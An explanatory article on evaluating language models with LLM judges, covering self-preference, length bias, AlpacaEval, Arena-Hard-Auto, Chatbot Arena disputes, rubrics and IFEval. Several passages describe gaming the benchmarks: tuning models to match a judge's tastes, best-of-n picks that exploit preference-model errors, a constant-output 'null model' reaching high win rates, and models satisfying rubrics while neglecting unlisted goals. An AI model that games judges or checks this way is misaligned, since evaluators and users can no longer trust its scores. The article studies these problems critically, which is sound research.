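When asked to identify which answers came from their students, the judges did about as well as guessing, or worse. But a small classifier trained for the task could tell which of the three students had written an answer 82.4 percent of the time. The answers therefore carried clear traces of the teacher, and those traces could affect a judge's ratings even if the judge couldn't identify the student.

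Qwen3-8B then rewrote the answers to remove either their style or their formatting. The score for the GPT and Gemini students fell from 17.5 percent to 9.0 percent without the style and to 9.8 percent without the formatting. Since a single model did all the rewriting, it may also have made the answers more alike in other ways. Leakage was smallest on mathematics and other questions with definite answers, and larger on writing and programming, where scoring is more subjective.

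### The same order under three judges

AlpacaEval's makers acknowledge that judges favour models similar to themselves but consider this less serious than length bias. Dubois and colleagues had three judges from different companies evaluate the same five models. One of the five, GPT-4 Turbo, was the reference, so a win rate below 50 in the table means the judge preferred GPT-4 Turbo's answers.

| Judge | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | GPT-4 (June 2023) | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
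|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4 | 32.7 | 30.2 | 19.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 28.2 | 20.5 | 16.7 |
| Mistral Large | 47.5 | 45.5 | 34.3 | 28.9 |

All three judges put the models in the same order. Claude ranked GPT-4 Turbo above itself, and Mistral Large ranked both of the other judges above itself. This is good evidence that self-preference doesn't outweigh large differences in quality. AlpacaEval's documentation says that training a model on the judge's answers doesn't seem to raise its win rate as much as being the judge does, so the problem mostly affects the judge's own entry. But it also warns that GPT-4 may be biased toward models tuned on its output.

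The scores in the table still look like self-preference. Claude gave every model below it a lower score than GPT-4 Turbo did, but gave itself a higher one. Mistral Large gave every model a higher score than GPT-4 Turbo did, but it raised its own by 12.8 points and the other three by an average of 6.9, so about 6 points of the increase were specific to its own answers. With so few models, some of this could be chance or a legitimate difference in taste.

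A bias of 6 points couldn't have changed this ranking much. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, most neighbouring models were 8 to 11 points apart, and only Mistral Large and the older GPT-4 were closer. A judge can add several points to its own score and still rank second if its score without the bias would have been far enough below the top model's.

Agreement between judges is also weaker confirmation than it seems, because they can share preferences. In Wu and Aji's experiment, GPT-4 and Claude agreed with each other at a Cohen's kappa of 0.51, but their agreement with the experts was only 0.09 and 0.14. Replacing GPT-4 with Claude in that experiment would have largely kept the preference for long, polished answers.

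A bias of this size matters when models are close competitors. Awuni and colleagues examined AlpacaEval 2's ten highest-ranked models in May 2026 and found that the typical gap between neighbours was 1.09 points. The average family preference they found, 6.7 points, was larger than eight of the nine gaps. They caution that the two figures measure different things, so this doesn't show that any particular model was ranked wrongly. But even a 2-point preference would be enough to reverse a typical pair of neighbours if the judge were related to only one of them.

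## Models tuned to win and the tests designed in response

In 2023 AlpacaEval's win rates agreed well with human votes, but few developers had yet trained a model to score well with a GPT-4 judge. Models mostly scored higher because their answers were better. Over the next year developers found ways to raise the win rate directly. A higher score could then come from better answers, a closer match to GPT-4's preferences, or both. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. Tests with answer keys help distinguish better answers from a closer match to GPT-4's preferences, because their scoring doesn't depend on a judge's preferences.

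### Training on the longest answers

In *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024), Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues tuned Llama 2 7B on only the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers. For a second version, they had GPT-3.5 Turbo criticise each of those answers and write a better one, for instance with more detail or bullet points. For a third, they also added random noise to the training inputs, a known technique called NEFTune. The table compares AlpacaEval 2 results with the average score on four tests with fixed answers. The untuned base model averaged 53.1 on those four tests.

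| Training data | Average answer (characters) | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Fixed-answer average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 52,000 Alpaca examples | 586 | 2.74 | just over 53 |
| LIMA's 1,000 examples | 1,360 | 2.74 | 55.9 |
| Alpaca's 1,000 longest | 1,810 | 3.16 | about 54 |
| The same, rewritten | 1,732 | 6.00 | 56.4 |
| The same, rewritten, with noise | 1,801 | 7.88 | 56.5 |

Making the answers three times as long raised the win rate by only 0.4 points, which could be chance. Rewriting the training answers then nearly doubled the win rate, although the model's own answers became slightly shorter. GPT-4 judges tend to score detail and bullet points highly, so some of that increase may reflect style, but some was real, since the rewritten examples also improved results on the fixed-answer tests. Still, the win rate almost tripled from the first row to the last, while the fixed-answer average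 rose by about 3 points.

Zhao and colleagues argue that length bias doesn't explain their results. In 425 comparisons, people told to ignore length preferred the model trained on the longest answers over the one trained on all of Alpaca 71 percent of the time. The group also made the full-Alpaca model write at least 150 tokens per answer, and GPT-4 still preferred the other model. This control is weak because a model forced to continue past its natural end probably adds filler. A better control used Mistral 7B, with different prompts that brought the average answers to 197 and 184 tokens. The model trained on long answers still won.

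### Training on GPT-4's preferences

A developer can also train a model on GPT-4's ratings of other models' answers. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 instructions and had each one answered by four models drawn at random from a pool of 17. GPT-4 read the four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 on following the instruction, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. This produced ratings for 255,864 answers.

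The group trained a reward model on these ratings and some human preference data, then used it for reinforcement learning on UltraLM-13B, a chat model built on LLaMA. The model's win rate on the first version of AlpacaEval rose from 80.7 to 86.3 percent, and its average on a set of question-answering and multiple-choice tests from 63.3 to 64.3. Cui and colleagues call the second gain marginal and note that OpenAI had reported the same pattern for training on human feedback.

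Three people also judged some of the comparisons. Across 266 pairs from three test sets, the tuned model's average win rate was 64.3 percent by the people's majority verdict and 67.3 percent by GPT-4's. These averages are close because larger differences on the individual sets partly cancel out. GPT-4 gave the model a win rate 15 points higher than people did on one set, 5 points higher on AlpacaEval, and 11 points lower on the third.

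Hugging Face researchers soon used the same ratings in a simpler way. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, first tuned Mistral 7B on about 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. For each UltraFeedback instruction they then took the answer that GPT-4 had scored highest, *y*₊, and one of the other three at random, *y*₋. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on such pairs by minimising

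$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_+\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_-\mid x)}\right)$$

where *x* is the instruction, *π* is the probability that the model now gives to an answer, *π*₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, and *β* was 0.1. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. If the model comes to give the better answer twice its old probability and the worse one half, the loss falls to 0.626. No separate reward model is necessary, and the training took only a few hours on 16 GPUs.

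| Training of Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval, version 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 6.64 | 85.7 |
| Then more instruction tuning, on GPT-4's favourite answers | 6.19 | 78.5 |
| Then DPO instead, one pass through the data | 7.00 | 86.1 |
| Then DPO instead, three passes (the released Zephyr) | 7.34 | 90.6 |
| DPO without any instruction tuning | 4.76 | 30.8 |

Training the model to copy the answers GPT-4 rated highest lowered its scores on both tests, while training it on the contrast between better and worse answers raised them. The scores kept rising even after the model had overfitted, ranking its training pairs perfectly but new pairs less accurately.

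Zephyr finished slightly above GPT-3.5 Turbo on AlpacaEval, 90.6 to 89.4, and 2 points below Llama 2 Chat 70B, a model ten times its size. On MMLU it scored 61.4 percent, against 69.8 for the larger Llama and 70.0 for GPT-3.5. It was much weaker than the commercial models at mathematics and coding. The paper reports no MMLU score for the version without DPO, so readers can't tell how much DPO added to the model's knowledge. Tunstall and colleagues say their main limitation is the use of GPT-4 as judge, which has known biases.

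Many variants of DPO followed, and researchers often used AlpacaEval 2 to decide which was best. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) compared the components of more than ten such methods, combined the useful ones, and raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 22.9 to 51.7 percent. That put a small model ahead of GPT-4 Turbo, perhaps because the training matched preferences of the judge other than length. *RainbowPO* also used AlpacaEval 2 to choose between components and settings, so part of the final score probably comes from having tried many options on the same 805 instructions.

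### Picking the best of sixteen answers

Best-of-n sampling raises the win rate without any training. The model writes *n* answers to the same instruction, a preference model scores them, and the user sees only the winner:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{1 \le i \le n} r(x, y_i)$$

where *r* is the preference model's score. If the judge had exactly the same preferences as this model, the best of 16 answers would beat one fresh answer from the same chatbot 16 times out of 17, or 94 percent of the time. In Cui and colleagues' experiment, UltraLM-13B's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 76.5 percent with one answer to 84.6 with the best of two and 91.5 with the best of 16. Its weights, and so its knowledge, were exactly the same throughout.

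Users can still benefit, since the chosen answer may be the best of the sixteen. Suppose the preference model's score is an answer's quality plus an error unrelated to quality, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 16 answers will then score about 2.5 points above average, but only half of that is quality. If the benchmark's judge makes the same errors, all 2.5 points will count as improvement.

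Results can be worse in practice. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) trained small preference models on AlpacaFarm's data and checked their choices with a larger one. Quality improved with more samples up to a point and then declined. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a bigger sample is more likely to contain an answer that exploits the preference model's mistakes. However, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proved that a well-chosen *n* gives the best achievable win rate under mild conditions, including a good enough preference model.

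Snorkel AI, a company that develops training data, combined preference training with best-of-n. According to the model card for its *Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO*, the company started with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and ran three rounds of training. In each round, it generated five answers per prompt, ranked them with PairRM, a small preference model, and applied DPO to the top and bottom answers. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 14.7 to 30.2 percent, and choosing the best of 16 answers raised it to 34.9 percent, second only to GPT-4 Turbo.

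The card lists the finished model's scores on tests with answer keys, such as 60.8 percent on MMLU, but not the starting model's. Arena-Hard-Auto, the benchmark of 500 difficult questions, allows a better comparison because its April 2024 leaderboard used the same version of GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard-Auto |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 14.7 | 12.6 |
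| Snorkel's tuned version, one answer | 30.2 | 20.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | 14.1 | 24.8 |

The Snorkel model scored more than twice as high as GPT-3.5 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, but lower than GPT-3.5 Turbo on the harder questions of Arena-Hard-Auto. Training raised its odds of beating the reference model 2.5-fold on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.8-fold on Arena-Hard-Auto. A Snorkel AI engineer wrote in *How Snorkel topped the AlpacaEval leaderboard (and why we’re not there anymore)* (2024) that both PairRM and the AlpacaEval judge favoured long answers, and that the company had itself asked for scores to account for length.

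All these methods produced working chatbots, but *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports that even a "null model", which returns the same irrelevant text for every instruction, could reach a length-controlled win rate of 86.5 percent.

### Harder questions from real users

Many of AlpacaEval's requests are too easy to reveal much about a strong model. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built Arena-Hard-Auto from 200,000 prompts that visitors typed into Chatbot Arena. A program grouped the prompts into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then counted how many of seven qualities each prompt had, such as being specific, needing expert knowledge or requiring several steps. The researchers kept prompts with at least six and drew two from each of 250 good topics.

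The judge writes its own answer first and then compares the tested model's answer with one from GPT-4, choosing one of five verdicts from "much better" to "much worse". It judges the two answers in both orders, for a total of 1,000 judgements per model. The table compares the benchmark with two older ones on 20 leading models of April 2024. Two models count as separated when the 95 percent confidence intervals of their scores don't overlap. Agreement is the average over pairs of models, where a pair counts as 1 if a benchmark and Chatbot Arena both separate the models in the same order, -1 if they separate them in opposite orders, and 0 otherwise.

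| | Arena-Hard-Auto | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of models separated | 87.4% | 83.2% | 22.6% |
| Agreement with Chatbot Arena | 90.9% | 82.5% | 26.6% |
| Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Cost per model | $20 | $10 | $10 |

Of the 190 pairs of models, Arena-Hard-Auto separated 166, AlpacaEval 158 and MT-Bench 43. Their Spearman correlations are almost equal, so a developer who looked only at those could easily miss that MT-Bench fails to separate most of the pairs.

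Judges still give higher scores to more detailed answers when the questions are harder. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, which announced the benchmark, reports that asking GPT-3.5 Turbo for as much detail as possible raised its score from 23.2 to 29.9, and from 28.0 to 40.8 with Claude 3 Opus as the judge.

### Chatbot Arena as the yardstick

Arena-Hard-Auto and AlpacaEval both cite their agreement with Chatbot Arena as evidence that they work. That evidence is weaker if developers can also tune their models to Arena. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million Arena votes and 243 models and argued that developers had done so.

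Their main complaint is that Arena let companies privately test unreleased versions under false names and publish only the score they chose. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. Even if all 27 had been equally good, some would have scored higher than others by luck, so a company that publishes only its best score will tend to overstate its model's strength.

Singh and colleagues also found that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from Arena's votes, and that Arena had removed 205 models although it officially listed only 47 as retired. When they trained models on different data mixtures, raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70 percent increased the win rate on Arena-Hard-Auto from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. They recommended that Arena publish every score permanently, limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time,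 and announce all removals. Eight of the 13 authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

Arena replied that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer. It calculated that choosing the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes adds about 11 points to a rating, and that the gain disappears as new votes arrive. By the Elo formula, 11 extra points raise the chance of beating an otherwise equal opponent from 50 to 51.6 percent. Arena also objected that the training experiment had used Arena-Hard-Auto, where an LLM judges answers to a fixed set of questions, instead of Arena itself.

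The second objection is right, but it makes the experiment evidence against Arena-Hard-Auto. That benchmark took its questions from Arena, so a company with a large share of Arena's data has an advantage on it. A third dispute is mostly about definitions. Arena put the share of open models at 40.9 percent and criticized the paper for reporting 8.8. The paper's figure is 8.9 percent, and it covers only fully open-source models. Adding the paper's 29.7 percent for models with published weights gives 38.6, close to Arena's number.

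Arena's answer about private testing addresses only ratings that were too high by chance, which new votes will correct. New votes won't correct the rating of a version that really does win more votes because it is chattier or uses more formatting. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, complained that Arena's first response had skipped the point about companies testing dozens of versions and publishing only the best.

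Llama 4 is the usual example of a model tuned to win. According to Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data, the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for the leaderboard responded to "what time is it?" with bullet points, bold text and emojis instead of a simple answer. Surge also disagreed with 52 percent of a sample of 500 Arena votes. The company has a commercial interest in finding the public's votes unreliable, and people often disagree about such answers, so the figure doesn't show that half the votes were wrong.

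Arena promised to mark retired models clearly. If a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, Arena would also label the released model's score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. The paper's first recommendation was to publish the scores of unreleased versions, which Arena did not promise to do.

### Panels of several judges

Using several judges is meant to reduce the influence of any one judge's errors and biases. If three judges are each right 80 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right about 90 percent of the time, but only 80 percent if they all make the same mistakes. LLM judges are somewhere in between because they share some preferences, as GPT-4 and Claude did in Wu and Aji's experiment.

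Arena-Hard used a single judge to score models and a panel only to check how its prompts had been labeled. The majority vote of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro was taken as the correct label for each of 200 prompts. GPT-4 Turbo, which had labeled the whole collection, agreed with the majority 85.6 percent of the time.

LMSYS's comparison of two judges suggests that a panel isn't always better, because adding a weaker judge to a good one can reduce accuracy along with bias. Claude 3 Opus gave itself 71.8 on Arena-Hard-Auto, while GPT-4 Turbo gave it 60.4, so averaging the two would halve the difference. But Claude was also lenient in general, often treating errors in code and mathematics as minor. It gave Yi-34B-Chat 46.6, about twice GPT-4 Turbo's score of 23.1. Its agreement with Chatbot Arena was 66.7 percent, compared with 89.1 percent for GPT-4 Turbo.

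### Checklists and expert rubrics

A judge asked only which answer is better can apply any criteria, so *WildBench* (2024) gives it a checklist for each task. The tasks come from real users and often set several conditions at once, whereas AlpacaEval has many simple factual questions and about 20 requests for recipes. For a request to plan a cheap five-day trip without flights, the judge might have to check whether the plan covers all five days, stays within the budget and avoids flights. A polished answer that included a flight would then lose credit for breaking that condition.

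A rubric is a similar list with points attached, and an expert writes it for specialised work. Snorkel AI's engineer gives the example of a bank chatbot that must never offer anything resembling personal financial advice. A general judge might well prefer an answer with such advice because it is more helpful, so someone who knows the bank's obligations has to write the rule.

By October 2026, rubrics had become a common way to score language models and agents, according to Snorkel AI, which also lists several recent papers that use them as the reward in training. Training on rubrics brings back the original problem, because a model can learn to satisfy the rubric while neglecting everything the expert forgot to include. A judge usually still applies the rubric, and its biases can persist, as self-preference did in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*.

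### Instructions a program can check

A simple program can check whether a model followed some instructions, without a judge. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a set of 541 prompts containing 25 types of these instructions, including using a word a given number of times, avoiding commas and answering entirely in capital letters.

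One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, where and in what year, and adds "Use less than 487 words." The sample answer gives John Gamgee, London and 1876. The program counts about ten words and passes it. The table compares this check with the likely verdict of a GPT-4 judge that sees each answer next to a correct, well-organised one of 150 words. The GPT-4 verdicts are illustrations based on biases that researchers have measured, not recorded results.

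| Answer | IFEval's program | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| John Gamgee, London, 1876 | Pass | Probably loses, for lack of detail |
| The same, but with the wrong inventor | Pass | Loses |
| A correct and detailed history of 600 words | Fail | May well win |

The program gives no credit for extra detail, but it doesn't check whether the answer is true. The two methods are therefore better used together than as substitutes.

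Even simple checks can reject correct answers. If a user asks for an email ending in "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the formatting marks make an exact comparison fail. IFEval therefore also reports a loose score, which repeats the check after removing formatting marks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these. The loose score can be too generous, because an answer over the word limit may pass once its first line is removed. By the strict score, GPT-4 followed every checkable instruction in 76.9 percent of the prompts in November 2023, and PaLM 2 S, a small Google model, did so in 43.1 percent.

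Researchers still use IFEval as a standard measure of how well models follow instructions, as in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Newer tests extend it. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) adds images and Chinese, and lists several successors with more varied or combined conditions, including FollowBench, IFBench and ComplexBench. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests whether models can follow instructions that go against habits they acquired in training.

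Developers can also train models to do well on these tests. The program that checks an answer can supply the reward in reinforcement learning, and *MM-IFEval-Pro* cites two projects that use such methods to train models for precise instruction following. A model could become very good at the 25 known types without improving much on others, which is one reason to keep writing new types.

A model can do well with a judge without doing well on IFEval. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compared several ways of selecting a small, high-quality part of an instruction dataset, an approach that *AlpaGasus* and *Long Is More for Alignment* had made popular. Selection improved results on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but models trained on the full dataset consistently did better on IFEval, perhaps because the smaller sets covered too few kinds of instruction.
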